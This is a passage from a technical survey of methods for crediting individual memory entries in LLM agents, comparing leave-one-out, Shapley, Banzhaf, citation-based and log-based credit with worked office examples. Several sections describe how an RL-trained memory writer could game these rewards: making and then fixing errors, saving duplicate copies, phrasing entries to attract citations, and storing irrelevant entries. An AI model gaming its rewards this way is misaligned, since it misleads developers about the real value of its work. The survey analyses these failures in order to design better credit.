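Noise is a much bigger problem in finance. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that manage investment portfolios and save lessons from earlier decisions. Such agents usually credit a lesson with the results of the decisions that used it, so a lesson retrieved just before the market rises will look good whatever it contains. In four benchmark settings, this credit correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of an equal-weight portfolio, used as a proxy for the market, but only at −0.03 to 0.11 with what the lesson changed.

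The MemTrial agent retrieves four lessons for each decision, which makes 16 possible combinations. It drafts the decision eight times, once for each combination with an even number of lessons: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Every lesson appears in four of the drafts, and every pair appears in two. Once prices are known, the agent calculates what each draft would have earned. It then estimates each lesson's contribution, its Banzhaf value, by subtracting the average earnings of the four drafts without the lesson from the average of the four with it.

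Suppose the market rises, and the drafts with a certain lesson would have earned 5.1 percent on average, while the drafts without it would have earned 4.9 percent. Conventional credit for the lesson is 5.1 percent, nearly all of it due to the market, but the lesson's contribution is 0.2 percentage points. All eight drafts face the same prices, so subtracting the averages cancels the market's movement.

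Because it uses only half the combinations, the design can't separate a lesson's own effect from a joint effect of the other three, which Wu, Cai and Wang found adds 13 to 17 percent to the variance of the noise. The design also depends on an unusual feature of the task. They assume that the agent's trades are too small to move prices, so one day's prices can be used to score eight different decisions. An agent that books a removal firm would have to repeat the whole task for each combination.

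In a test with real prices but planted lessons of known quality, MemTrial's values had a correlation of 0.81 with the true quality after ten simulated years, compared with 0.08 for conventional credit. On real markets, the values were of little use. MemTrial uses them only after they have predicted results on new dates better than chance, and on two of the three real benchmarks it used them for at most 0.6 percent of decisions. Yet on one of those two benchmarks, the lessons had a detectable effect on about 85 percent of days. An entry's effect on one occasion can therefore be measured well without guaranteeing that the entry will help on the next.

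The rest of the time, MemTrial stayed close to the equal-weight portfolio, which explains its good results on those two benchmarks. When the competing agents used the same fallback, they came within 1 percent of MemTrial.

### When one writer collects all the credit

A memory writer in training usually writes every entry in the store. If a developer rewards it with the sum of its entries' credits, the size of that sum matters as much as how the method divides it among the entries.

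The numbers in this example are invented. The manager asks whether the contract has to go to the finance department. Without memory, the reader guesses correctly with probability 0.5. An outdated note says that finance approves the contract, and with only that note the reader is right with probability 0.1. A correction says that finance is no longer involved. With the correction, the reader is right with probability 0.6, whether or not it also sees the note.

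Memory as a whole raises the chance of success by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. Under leave-one-out, the note gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the correction gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the writer receives 0.5 in total. If it had written only the correction, it would have received 0.1 for equally good answers. Leave-one-out therefore credits the writer for repairing damage it caused, without deducting anything for the damage.

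The Shapley values average over the two possible orders:

$$\phi_{\text{note}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.1-0.5)+(0.6-0.6)\bigr] = -0.2$$

$$\phi_{\text{correction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.6-0.5)+(0.6-0.1)\bigr] = 0.3$$

They add up to 0.1, so the writer gains nothing by making a mistake and then correcting it. Grouping similar entries would preserve that total. But a note and its correction are about the same thing, so they might well end up in one group, where each would get 0.05 and the distinction between them would be lost.

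The totals for this illustration and for the office example are:

| Entries in the store | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Note and correction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the Shapley total matches the gain in every row. Under the Banzhaf value, the writer could raise its total from 0.6 to 0.75 by adding B, which repeats the information in A. The Shapley total also equals the full gain when the developer samples only a few orders, because the contributions in each complete order add up to that gain.

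However, because the Shapley values always sum to the gain from memory, rewarding the writer with their total gives all its writes one shared score, the outcome reward minus the score without memory. A developer could compute that score without the many extra runs that Shapley values require. The values provide finer credit only if training assigns each one to the write that produced the entry, which changes what the writer is rewarded for.

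### Payment for duplicates

The Shapley value also has a weakness when credit goes to individual entries or to different writers, because it can give credit to an unnecessary copy. In the office example, B gets 0.1, while leave-one-out would give it nothing.

Suppose two assistants write to a shared store, and the manager asks only who approves the contract. Each assistant has saved the answer, and either entry is enough to raise the chance of success by 0.6. Yang and colleagues prove that interchangeable harmful entries split the harm equally, and the same argument applies to interchangeable useful ones, so each assistant gets 0.3. If the first assistant now saves two more copies, each of the four entries gets 0.15. The first assistant's credit rises to 0.45 and the second's falls to 0.15, although the answers are no better than before.

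Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose using Shapley values to pay the owners of online documents. They argue that the method discourages duplication because each copy is worth less as the number of copies grows. In this example, however, the owner of three copies still earns more in total than the owner of one. They recognize that owners might produce content strategically, but expect this to be difficult because platforms keep their retrieval methods secret. Secrecy offers less protection against a writer trained by reinforcement learning, which can discover by trial and error that making copies earns it more credit.

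Copying an entry doesn't always increase a writer's credit, though. If the manager also asks for the deadline, which another assistant has saved in C, the assistant that saved A gets 0.3. If that assistant adds the copy B, its two entries together get only 0.2, and C's share rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The copy makes A less necessary, while C is still the only source of the deadline. A writer can gain by copying a fact that others have also saved, but it loses by copying one that is useful only together with someone else's entry.

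One remedy is to calculate a value for each writer instead of each entry. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) does this for a group of models that propose solutions, vote on them and share a memory. It measures a model's contribution by removing that model from every role at once, along with everything it added to the memory. If the developer of the two office assistants did the same, each assistant would get 0.3 however many copies it had saved. But one value per writer doesn't show which of that writer's entries were useful.

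The Banzhaf value reduces the credit differently. In the example with two assistants, the first would still receive 0.3 in total with two copies, but only 0.225 with three. However, in the table above, a writer that produced every entry could raise its Banzhaf total by adding a copy. The better rule therefore depends on whether several writers are competing for credit or one writer receives it all.

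## Attributing an answer to the passages retrieved for it

The tests described so far measure whether the reader completed a task. Other researchers start with a finished answer and try to work out which of the retrieved passages it came from. Companies whose search engines write answers from web pages need to know this to cite their sources properly, and perhaps one day to pay them. An entry that a reader receives from memory is also a retrieved passage, so memory researchers have borrowed the idea, and several have used it as a training reward.

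An answer can "come from" a passage in three senses: the answer may cite the passage, the passage may have changed what the model wrote, or the passage may have made the answer correct when it would otherwise have been wrong.

These senses often coincide, but the office move shows how they can differ. Suppose the manager asks who approves the contract, and the reader answers "Priya" and cites entry A. If entry B contains the same information, deleting A wouldn't change the answer, so the reader cited an entry it didn't need. If the reader instead repeats an outdated note and answers "finance", the note changed the answer but made it wrong. An entry warning that the old list of approvers is out of date could prevent that mistake without being cited.

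A developer who trains a memory writer mostly cares whether an entry made the answer correct. Establishing this takes the most resources, because it requires a known correct answer and a second run without the entry.

### Removing passages at random

ContextCite, the method that nearly matched MeClear, dates from 2024 and estimates which passages changed the answer. It removes random selections of passages and measures how probable the model's original answer remains each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

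$$\hat{f}(v) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ was present and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ is the passage's estimated influence. The fitting procedure favors *sparse* solutions, in which most weights are exactly zero. If an answer depends on only a few passages, the procedure needs far fewer runs than there are combinations of passages.

Suppose the office example with A, B and C uses the reader's chance of success as the score, all eight combinations and no preference for sparse solutions. The best-fitting weights are then 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.45 for C. These are the Banzhaf values from the previous section, because both calculations average the difference an entry makes over all combinations. The fitted model overestimates the chance of success with C alone, predicting 0.5 instead of the real 0.2, because a simple sum can't represent the fact that C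 is useless without A or B. A preference for sparsity strong enough to eliminate weights of 0.15 would remove both A and B and keep only C, so redundant passages can disappear here as they do under leave-one-out.

AttriBoT, also from 2024, approximates leave-one-out credit with less computation, for instance by using a smaller model in place of the large one. Even a very accurate approximation will still miss duplicated information, because leave-one-out itself does.

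Methods like ContextCite need the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025, *MAXSHAPLEY*), and a developer who uses someone else's model may not have access to them. These methods also explain the original answer whether or not it was correct. If the reader answered "finance", the outdated note gets a large positive weight for causing the error. A developer who knows the correct answer can instead fit the same linear model to a score for correctness, and the weights then estimate which passages made the answer right.

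### Scoring support for each point in the answer

Patel and colleagues want to pay the owners of web pages according to what each page contributed, and they want to do so without running the search engine again. Their method, MaxShapley, gives a language model the question, the finished answer and the sources. The model splits the answer into key points, gives each point $j$ a weight $w_j$, and scores how well each source $i$ supports it, which gives the numbers $v_{i,j}$. The value of any set of sources $I$ is then

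$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{i,j}$$

so each key point counts only through its best source. Exact Shapley values for this formula are easy to calculate. For a single key point, a source with a score of 0.8 covers the stretch from 0 to 0.8, and all the sources that cover a given stretch share it equally.

Suppose the answer gives both the approver and the deadline, each with a weight of 0.5. Entry A supports the approver with a score of 1, and entry B supports it with a score of 0.8 because B is less direct. Entry C supports the deadline with a score of 1. For the approver, A and B split the first 0.8 equally, getting 0.4 each, and A alone gets the remaining 0.2. After weighting, A's credit is 0.3, B's is 0.2 and C's is 0.5.

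With six sources and two key points, the model has to judge 12 pairs of source and key point, and it can judge several in one call. Calculating exact Shapley values from new answers would require generating and grading an answer for each of the 64 combinations of sources. On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require several sources, MaxShapley used 5.4 percent as many tokens as the exact calculation. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation that samples combinations, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to reach similar quality.

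Patel and colleagues measured quality mainly by comparing the sources the method selected with those people had marked as relevant. On MuSiQUE, the overlap (sources on both lists divided by sources on either) was 0.88. The method agreed less closely with the exact Shapley values, with a reported rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.5. A tau of exactly 0.5 would mean that a quarter of all pairs of sources were in the opposite order.

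Some disagreement is to be expected, because adding up key points assumes that each has value alone, but the office manager needs both facts. If A and B support the key point about the approver equally well, MaxShapley gives them a quarter of the credit each and C half. The exact values for the all-or-nothing task were a sixth each for A and B and two thirds for C.

MaxShapley also doesn't require a reference answer, so a source that supports a false statement can receive as much credit as one that supports a true statement. Its credit is best understood as a graded form of citation that identifies the passages supporting what the answer states, whether or not the reader needed them.

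### Citations and shared words as feedback

The simplest way to turn attribution into a reward is to have the model that writes the answer also list the memory entries it used. *In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called Reflective Memory Management. The model writes its answer and cites the entries in the same call. Each retrieved entry then receives a reward of +1 if the answer cites it and −1 if not.

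This reward trains a *reranker*, a small component that chooses five entries from the 20 that the retriever found. It uses a basic reinforcement learning rule:

$$\Delta\phi = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log P(\mathcal{M}_M \mid q, \mathcal{M}_K; \phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the reranker's weights, $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a fixed baseline. $P$ is the probability that the reranker chooses the entries $\mathcal{M}_M$ from the candidates $\mathcal{M}_K$ for question $q$. The update makes a choice more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

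The method adds almost no overhead and doesn't need to be given correct answers, so it can keep learning while people use the system. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer was right, so an outdated note that the reader repeats and cites earns +1. The reward also relies on the reader's own account of what it used. Patel and colleagues refer to research that found the citations of AI search engines highly unreliable and easy to manipulate.

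The full system improved accuracy on LongMemEval by more than 10 percent over a baseline without memory management. That figure also reflects a new way of storing conversations by topic. Tan and colleagues prompted a model to write these entries and didn't train it on citations. A model trained that way could get more reward by phrasing its entries so that the reader tends to cite them, even if the answers stayed the same.

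Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, replace citations with a count of shared words. The credit for an entry is the fraction of its words that also appear in the answer:

$$\tau_i = \frac{|\text{words}(\text{answer}) \cap \text{words}(m_i)|}{|\text{words}(m_i)|}$$

The system adds a fraction of this credit to the entry's importance, which helps determine how high the entry ranks in later searches. Entries that ranked lower in the current search receive less. When no reference answer is available, the system updates the importance only if the reader's average token probability, used as a measure of confidence, is at least 0.8. Anand and colleagues also built a version that deletes each entry and measures how much the answer changes. They use this version to study the quality of the credit, but their main results use the word count, which takes less computation.

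On LoCoMo, the feedback raised the share of relevant evidence found in the first five search results by 1.50 percentage points. Feedback that used the reference answers raised it by 1.84 points overall and by 8.05 points on questions that require several facts. Information about the correct answer therefore seems to matter most for those harder questions. The complete search system was 11.92 points better than plain similarity search, so most of its advantage came from parts other than the feedback.

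Anand and colleagues never lower an entry's importance. When they tried decay or negative updates, the share of evidence found for questions that require several facts fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points, because entries that had been idle for many sessions dropped out of the results before anyone needed them. That is a reason to be wary of giving −1 to every uncited entry. The danger is probably smaller in Tan and colleagues' system, because their reranker takes the question into account, so an entry that was useless for one question can still rank highly for another.

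### Fine-Mem: dividing the final reward

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Mem*, do train the writer, and they start from whether the answers were correct. The writer works through a long text in $T$ steps and can change the store at each one. A reader with fixed weights then answers $n$ questions. For question $j$ it receives the set of entries $M_j$, and its answer earns a score $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The method divides each score equally among the entries in $M_j$ and passes each share to the step that produced the entry. If $k_{t,j}$ of those entries came from step $t$, that step receives

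$$N_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,\frac{k_{t,j}}{|M_j|}$$

The reward for step $t$ combines this with an equal share of the average score, $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$:

$$r_t = (1-\beta)\,\frac{r}{T} + \beta N_t$$

The rewards for all the steps add up to $r$, whatever the value of $\beta$. For question $j$, there are $|M_j|$ shares of $s_j/(|M_j|\,n)$, which add up to $s_j/n$. Over all the questions, that makes $r$, so

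$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,r = r$$

This holds as long as the reader receives at least one entry for every question and each entry belongs to exactly one step.

Suppose the office assistant's writer takes eight steps, one for each session, and the reader then answers one question correctly after receiving the approver from session 2 and the deadline from session 5. Ma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so every step gets 0.0625 from the equal share. Steps 2 and 5 get another 0.25 each, for a total of 0.3125 each.

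Suppose the writer also saves the parking remark in session 7, the retriever returns it with the other two entries, and the answer is still correct. Steps 2, 5 and 7 then get 0.229 each. The total is 1 in both cases, but step 7 has gained 0.167 for an entry that didn't contribute to the answer. Training compares the rewards that different attempts received at the same step, so it would encourage saving the parking remark.

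Ma and colleagues argue that the constant total keeps the rewards consistent with the original objective. However, a step can increase its own share without improving any answer. They call the retrieved entries evidence, but an entry gets credit whether or not the reader used it. The credit shows only that the entry was present when the answer succeeded, not that the answer came from it in any of the three senses. Averaging over many questions helps, since the parking remark should be retrieved for few successful answers. But when the writer deletes an outdated note, that step gets only the equal share, no matter how many errors it prevented, because the retriever can't return a deleted entry.

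In the experiments, a writer trained on the outcome reward alone scored an average of 0.627 on two benchmarks, and adding attribution changed this to 0.622. Ma and colleagues also tried adding a reward after each step for answering five questions about the new piece of text using the current store. With that reward the average was 0.639, and with both additions it was 0.663. Attribution by itself made the stores about a third smaller, but it improved the answers only when the writer also received the reward after each step. Performance was best at $\beta = 0.5$ and fell at higher values, especially on the benchmark that the writer hadn't trained on.

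### The same answer under five rules

Suppose the reader receives A, B, C and an entry that reads "The parking is free." It answers, "Priya approves the removal contract, and the signing deadline is June 14," and cites A and C. It would have succeeded with C and at least one of A and B, and failed otherwise. The entries would get this credit:

| Credit based on | A | B | C | Parking remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
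| Citations (Tan and colleagues) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Shared words (Anand and colleagues) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Support for key points (Patel and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Retrieval for a correct answer (Ma and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The row for key points is based on the assumption that A and B support the approver equally well, and the row for retrieval shows $N_t$ before the equal share is applied. When every word is counted, the parking remark scores higher than B because two of its four words, "the" and "is", also appear in the answer. B shares only "contract" and "Priya" with the answer.

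If Priya had since handed the job to someone else, the answer would be wrong, but the first three rows would stay the same and the retrieval row would drop to zero. Leave-one-out is the only rule in the table that requires running the reader again, and the only one that gives A no credit.

### Using labels for the relevant evidence

Some training data includes labels for the parts of a conversation that contain the answer to each question. A developer can use these labels, instead of what the retriever returned, to trace a question back to the session in which the writer should have saved something.

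Yue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mem-T*, combine the labels with the success of the answer. Their system searches the store and answers each question several times, and each attempt $v$ gets an advantage $A(v)$. The credit for a write $a$ is the average over attempts of

$$A(v)\,\bigl(E_a + 0.1\,U_{a,v}\bigr)$$

where $E_a$ is 1 if the write processed a labeled passage, and $U_{a,v}$ is 1 if the search in that attempt returned the resulting entry. Both are otherwise 0. Yue and colleagues then keep the better half of the writes of each type and train the writer to imitate them.

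A correct label doesn't guarantee a good entry, though, because the system also stores the raw conversation. If the writer misspells Priya's name and the reader finds the correct spelling in the raw text, the faulty entry still earns nearly full credit. Leaving out the writer's training lowered the F1 score on LoCoMo from 58.7 to 55.4, which shows that the training helped but not that this kind of credit works better than one shared score.

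*UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the entries themselves. It collects the current versions of all entries the writer created from the labeled passages and gives only those to a reader with fixed weights. If the reader answers correctly, every step that processed a labeled passage earns a point. This tests whether the entries are *sufficient*, whereas deletion tests whether an entry is *necessary*. If the writer saves A in session 2 and the copy B in session 7, leave-one-out gives A no credit, but *UNI-MEM* gives it a point because A and C are enough for the answer. *UNI-MEM* would also give a point if the reader could have guessed the answer without any memory.

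Xia and colleagues extend the same score to every later step that changed or deleted the entry. A step therefore shares the credit for a success if it corrected an old entry, or the blame for a failure if it ruined one. When the system searches the store and fails to answer, they penalize the search only if the stored evidence was sufficient.

In their experiments on LoCoMo, assigning credit to individual steps and searches instead of using a shared score raised the share of correct answers from 77.0 to 78.2 percent, and from 84.0 to 87.1 percent when the model had first learned from demonstrations. Extending credit to later changes added another 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. The gains are modest, but they are better evidence for finer credit than the Fine-Mem results, where attribution alone had no benefit.

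Xia and colleagues' method still blurs credit when a question needs several facts. If the writer saved the deadline but not the approver, the answer is wrong and both sessions get zero. Fei and colleagues avoid this by grading the parts of the answer separately. For each question $q$, a judge model determines how fully the answer recovers the labeled facts from each part $t$ of the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The credit for part $t$ is the average over $Q_t$, the questions that draw on it:

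$$\text{credit}_t = \frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q \in Q_t} c_q[t]$$

An answer that gives only the deadline now earns 1 for session 5 and 0 for session 2.

This comes close to identifying which write made each part of the answer correct, but Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is "evidence-based rather than counterfactual". The reader may have taken the deadline from the entry written in session 5, taken it from a copy saved later, or guessed it, and session 5 would get the same credit each time. They also left comparing this credit with a shared score to future work, so their writer's strong results don't show how much the attribution contributed.

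## What records of retrieval and success can determine

Most of the methods described so far need extra runs or labeled evidence, and a deployed system usually has neither. When the office manager asks a question, the system retrieves some entries, answers once, and perhaps finds out whether the answer was right. The resulting log has one line per task, listing the entries the system retrieved and whether it succeeded. *Observational credit* is credit that a developer assigns using such records, without removing entries or rerunning tasks.

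### Moving each score toward the reward

The usual method keeps a score for every entry and adjusts it each time the system retrieves that entry. MemRL (2026), a memory system that later researchers use as a point of comparison, works this way. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, write the update as

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r - Q_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the score of entry $i$, $r$ is the reward for the whole task and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. Entries that the system didn't retrieve keep their scores. For the next task, the system ranks entries by a mixture of their scores and their similarity to the question.

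If each entry starts with a score of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, a success raises the score of every retrieved entry to 0.65. If the system retrieves the same entries for the next task and fails, their scores all drop to 0.455. The update moves every retrieved entry's score toward the same reward, regardless of how the entry affected the outcome.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Memory Agent*, use an average instead. Their system stores lessons from problems about the position of objects in images. The score of a lesson that the system has retrieved $n$ times, for a total reward of $c$, is

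$$v = \frac{\lambda v_0 + c}{\lambda + n}$$

where $v_0$ is the starting score and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the score stays near it while $n$ is small.

Such scores can help a system choose entries. With each of four models, the system's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points above the best alternative. In a separate test on one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues got the best results by weighting the score and similarity equally. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that evaluations of later tasks can serve as labels for the quality of stored memories, with no separate labelling needed. But a score that is good enough for choosing entries can still be a poor measure of what each entry contributed.

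### Average reward is not the effect of an entry

Yang and colleagues separate two quantities. The first is the average reward on tasks for which the system retrieved entry $i$, which they call $\mu_i$. This is what the scores estimate. The second is the effect of retrieving the entry:

$$\theta_i = v_i^1 - v_i^0$$

Here $v_i^1$ is the average reward if someone made the system include the entry, and $v_i^0$ is the average if someone made it leave the entry out, with the same tasks and the same other entries in both cases. The difference between the two quantities is

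$$\mu_i - \theta_i = v_i^0 + a_i, \qquad a_i = \mu_i - v_i^1$$

The term $v_i^0$ is the success the system would have had anyway. The term $a_i$ arises because a retriever doesn't pick entries at random. It may return some entries mostly for easy questions, or mostly together with better entries.

Suppose the reader answers the manager's questions correctly with probability 0.8 when it has the right entry and 0.2 when it doesn't, and the retriever finds the right entry half the time. The parking remark never affects an answer. But it mentions the removal firm, so when the retriever returns it, the right entry is there too in 80 percent of cases. The average reward with the remark is then

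$$\mu = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Average success would be 0.5 whether someone forced the remark into every task or kept it out of every task, so its effect is zero. The 0.68 is a baseline of 0.5 plus a bias of 0.18 from the other entries retrieved with it.

A longer log doesn't help. If $\hat{Q}_i$ is the average reward over $n_i$ retrievals, and those rewards are independent with the same mean and a variance of $\sigma_i^2$, the expected squared error is

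$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{Q}_i - \theta_i)^2\bigr] = (v_i^0 + a_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

Yang and colleagues call this the gap-variance decomposition. For the parking remark, the first term is 0.462 and the variance is about 0.218. The total error is 0.484 after 10 retrievals and 0.463 after 1,000, so nearly all of it remains however many times the remark is retrieved. The step-by-step update is a little worse because it gives recent tasks a fixed weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the remark's score would keep fluctuating around 0.68 with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

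The bias changes how entries rank because the baseline differs between them. Suppose another entry raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 on questions that nothing else in the store helps with. Its average reward is 0.6, so it ranks below the useless remark.

The same thing can happen to a harmful entry. If the remark distracted the reader and lowered its chance of success by 0.05, its average reward would be 0.63, still above the 0.5 the system would achieve without it. Yang and colleagues call this the *memory-reward trap*, in which an entry with no benefit, or a negative effect, looks better than the baseline. Since the system uses the scores to retrieve entries, it may retrieve the remark more often.

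Retrieving neglected entries more often gives the system more data about them, but it also gives worthless entries more chances to be retrieved during a successful task. To test this, Yang and colleagues blanked out the content of 10 percent of the entries after the first round of training on operating-system tasks, but kept the titles so the retriever could still find them. Over ten rounds, MemRL raised each blank entry's score on an average of 3.7 occasions. With a bonus for rarely retrieved entries, the average rose to 7.2. The success rate in the last round was 78.4 percent with the bonus and 79.2 percent without it.

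RoMeRL, the paper's own system, raised the score of a blank entry 2.4 times and reached 82.0 percent. It keeps at most four entries for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the latest failure, and an earlier failure with a high score. New attempts replace old ones, which soon removes most blank entries.

The scores still follow the same update. A replacement inherits the score of the entry it replaces, so some of its credit comes from tasks for which the old entry was retrieved. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, about 17 percent of any inherited error remains after five retrievals. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoMeRL doesn't fully solve the problem of causal credit.

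### Why a fixed number of entries hides every value

A more careful calculation could compare tasks on which the system retrieved different combinations of entries. If success was common when the right entry was present and rare when only the parking remark was present, a statistical model could credit the right entry. Behnam treats the log as an experiment that nobody designed and asks when it contains enough information for this calculation.

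In the simplest model, the expected outcome of a task is a baseline plus the values of the retrieved entries. Suppose a store contains four entries, W, X, Y and Z, and the system retrieves every possible pair many times. That gives six average outcomes for five unknown numbers, which looks like enough. Yet all three of these explanations fit:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
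| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Predicted success with W and X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted success with Y and Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The other four pairs match as well. Raising every value by $s$ adds $2s$ to the prediction for any pair, and lowering the baseline by $2s$ takes it away again:

$$(b - 2s) + (v_i + s) + (v_j + s) = b + v_i + v_j$$

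Z may be useless, helpful or harmful, and no number of additional pairs would show which. Standard software does not warn about this. A least-squares fit with the smallest possible values would give Z a value of 0.025 in all three cases.

Behnam proves the general result for Shapley values, which in this simple model are the values in the table. If the system retrieves exactly $k$ entries for every task, the log cannot determine any entry's value, however long it is. The proof also covers entries that overlap or depend on each other. It adds $s(|S| - k)$ to any function that gives the expected outcome for each set of entries $S$, where $|S|$ is the number of entries in the set. This adds nothing for sets of size $k$, so the log looks the same, but it raises every entry's Shapley value by $s$. If outcomes are successes or failures and neither is ever certain, no estimation method can approach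 the true values as the log grows.

The main assumption is that the expected outcome depends only on the question and the set of retrieved entries, so it can't change as the writer rewrites those entries. The theorem doesn't require the entries' values to be additive, and allowing interactions between entries only increases the number of unknowns.

The differences between the entries' values are the same in all three explanations. For example, W is worth 0.2 more than Z, because the success rate is 0.6 with W and X but 0.4 with Z and X. A developer can therefore learn from the log which entries to prefer when the system will fill the same number of places anyway, but not whether an entry is better than an empty place or whether memory helps at all.

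This matters if a writer's reward is the sum of its entries' values. In the table, that sum is 0.4, 0.8 or 0, depending on which explanation the software happens to use. Each increase of 0.1 in $s$ would also raise the writer's reward by 0.1 for every entry it has saved, which would encourage it to save more.

If the system always retrieves entries W and X together, the log can't determine even the difference between their values. It can determine at most their combined value, so a system can treat the pair as one entry without losing anything the log could have determined.

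### Fourteen benchmarks and no determined values

Behnam then checked the logs that 14 common benchmarks produce, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The check needs only the number of times the system retrieved each entry and each pair of entries, so it doesn't require any answers. Different retrieval sizes gave 55 configurations, and the log didn't determine the value of any entry in any of them.

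Every configuration retrieved a fixed number of entries, at least within each group of entries that ever appeared together, and that alone was enough to keep the records from determining individual entries' values. In addition, 12 of the benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own store. HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, asks each question once and supplies about ten paragraphs with it. Even if retrieval sizes varied, one question could determine at most one of those ten paragraphs' values. The records also can't determine most of the differences between those values, because paragraphs retrieved for the same question always appear together.

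These benchmarks were designed to compare whole systems, and the result is no reason to stop using them for that. But values for individual entries calculated from such a log depend partly on the method of calculation. The same is true of values calculated from the log of a deployed assistant that always retrieves five entries.

### Changing what the system retrieves

Varying the number of entries can solve this problem. In the example with four entries, some tasks with only Z would be enough to distinguish the three explanations, which predict success rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for those tasks.

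In practice, varying the number of retrieved entries isn't enough. A retriever that ranks entries by similarity returns the same top three for a question whether it retrieves three, five or eight. If those three never appear for other questions, raising each of their values by $s/3$ and lowering the baseline by $s$ changes no prediction for that question. If every question has its own top three in this way, the same change to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, so the records can't determine those entries' values.

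Behnam's method, LEDGER, therefore makes three changes. All questions share one store. The number of places for retrieved entries varies at random among three, five and eight. About 40 percent of the places go to the least often retrieved of the 20 entries most similar to the question, and the rest go to the most similar entries. With five places, the reader gets the two least often retrieved of those 20 and the three most similar, or fewer than five entries if the two groups overlap. LEDGER then reports a value with a margin of error for each entry whose value the log determines, and marks the others as undetermined.

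The main test combined the paragraphs of 300 HotpotQA questions into one store of 2,971 entries and retrieved for each question 24 times. All the methods in this comparison varied the retrieval size:

| Retrieval method | Share of entries with a determined value | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar entries | 0.001 | – |
| LEDGER | 0.797 | −2.6 |
| Random entries on 10 percent of tasks | 0.001 | −3.0 |
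| Random entries on 30 percent of tasks | 0.989 | −13.3 |
| Small random changes to similarity | 0.983 | −14.0 |

LEDGER's accuracy was measured on 1,600 other questions, with a 95 percent interval of −4.2 to −0.9 points for the change, and the random methods' accuracy was measured on 300. Choosing neglected entries that are still relevant evidently reduces accuracy much less than choosing at random. LEDGER's loss came from questions for which retrieval by similarity had already found all the evidence. On those questions, neglected entries displaced some of the evidence and accuracy fell by 6.9 points. On the remaining questions, accuracy rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

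The results on other data are mixed. On LoCoMo, LEDGER's retrieval raised accuracy by 2.7 points, probably because similarity search had found only about a quarter of the evidence. But in a test on two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER's retrieval determined only 32 percent of the values, compared with 19 percent for retrieving the most similar entries. On LongMemEval, the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero.

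The 2.6-point loss also excludes any loss from sharing a store. On LongMemEval, answering from a shared store instead of a separate store for each question lowered accuracy by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the reader model. This drop matters less for the office assistant, whose entries already share a store.

### A determined value can still be wrong

An entry's value is determined if the log and the model together allow only one number for it. That number is the entry's effect only if the model is right, and LEDGER's tests on real data assume that the values of entries add up. In the earlier office example, the values don't add up, because the deadline is useless without the approver and a second copy of the approver adds nothing. Including interactions between pairs of entries would require estimating about 4.4 million numbers for the HotpotQA store from 7,200 retrievals.

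Fitting all the entries together deals with much of the memory-reward trap. Once the model includes the right entry, the parking remark no longer gets credit for appearing beside it. But if the retriever returns the remark mostly for easy questions, the remark still gets credit for successes that are due to the questions being easy. Behnam therefore describes the values from real logs as associations, unless retrieval is independent of the question or the model accounts for the relevant differences between questions. A developer who can rerun tasks can avoid this problem by deleting the entry and running them again.

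Better estimates of entries' values don't necessarily lead to better decisions about which entries to keep. In a simulation with 40 entries of known value, LEDGER's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values for the 31 entries it reported, compared with 0.72 for average rewards over all 40. Yet when Behnam kept only the 30 percent of entries that each method rated highest, average rewards led to 7.1 successes in 300 tasks, the true Shapley values to 6.5, and LEDGER to 5.5. With so few successes, the order could easily change in another simulation. Behnam didn't complete the planned test on real data.

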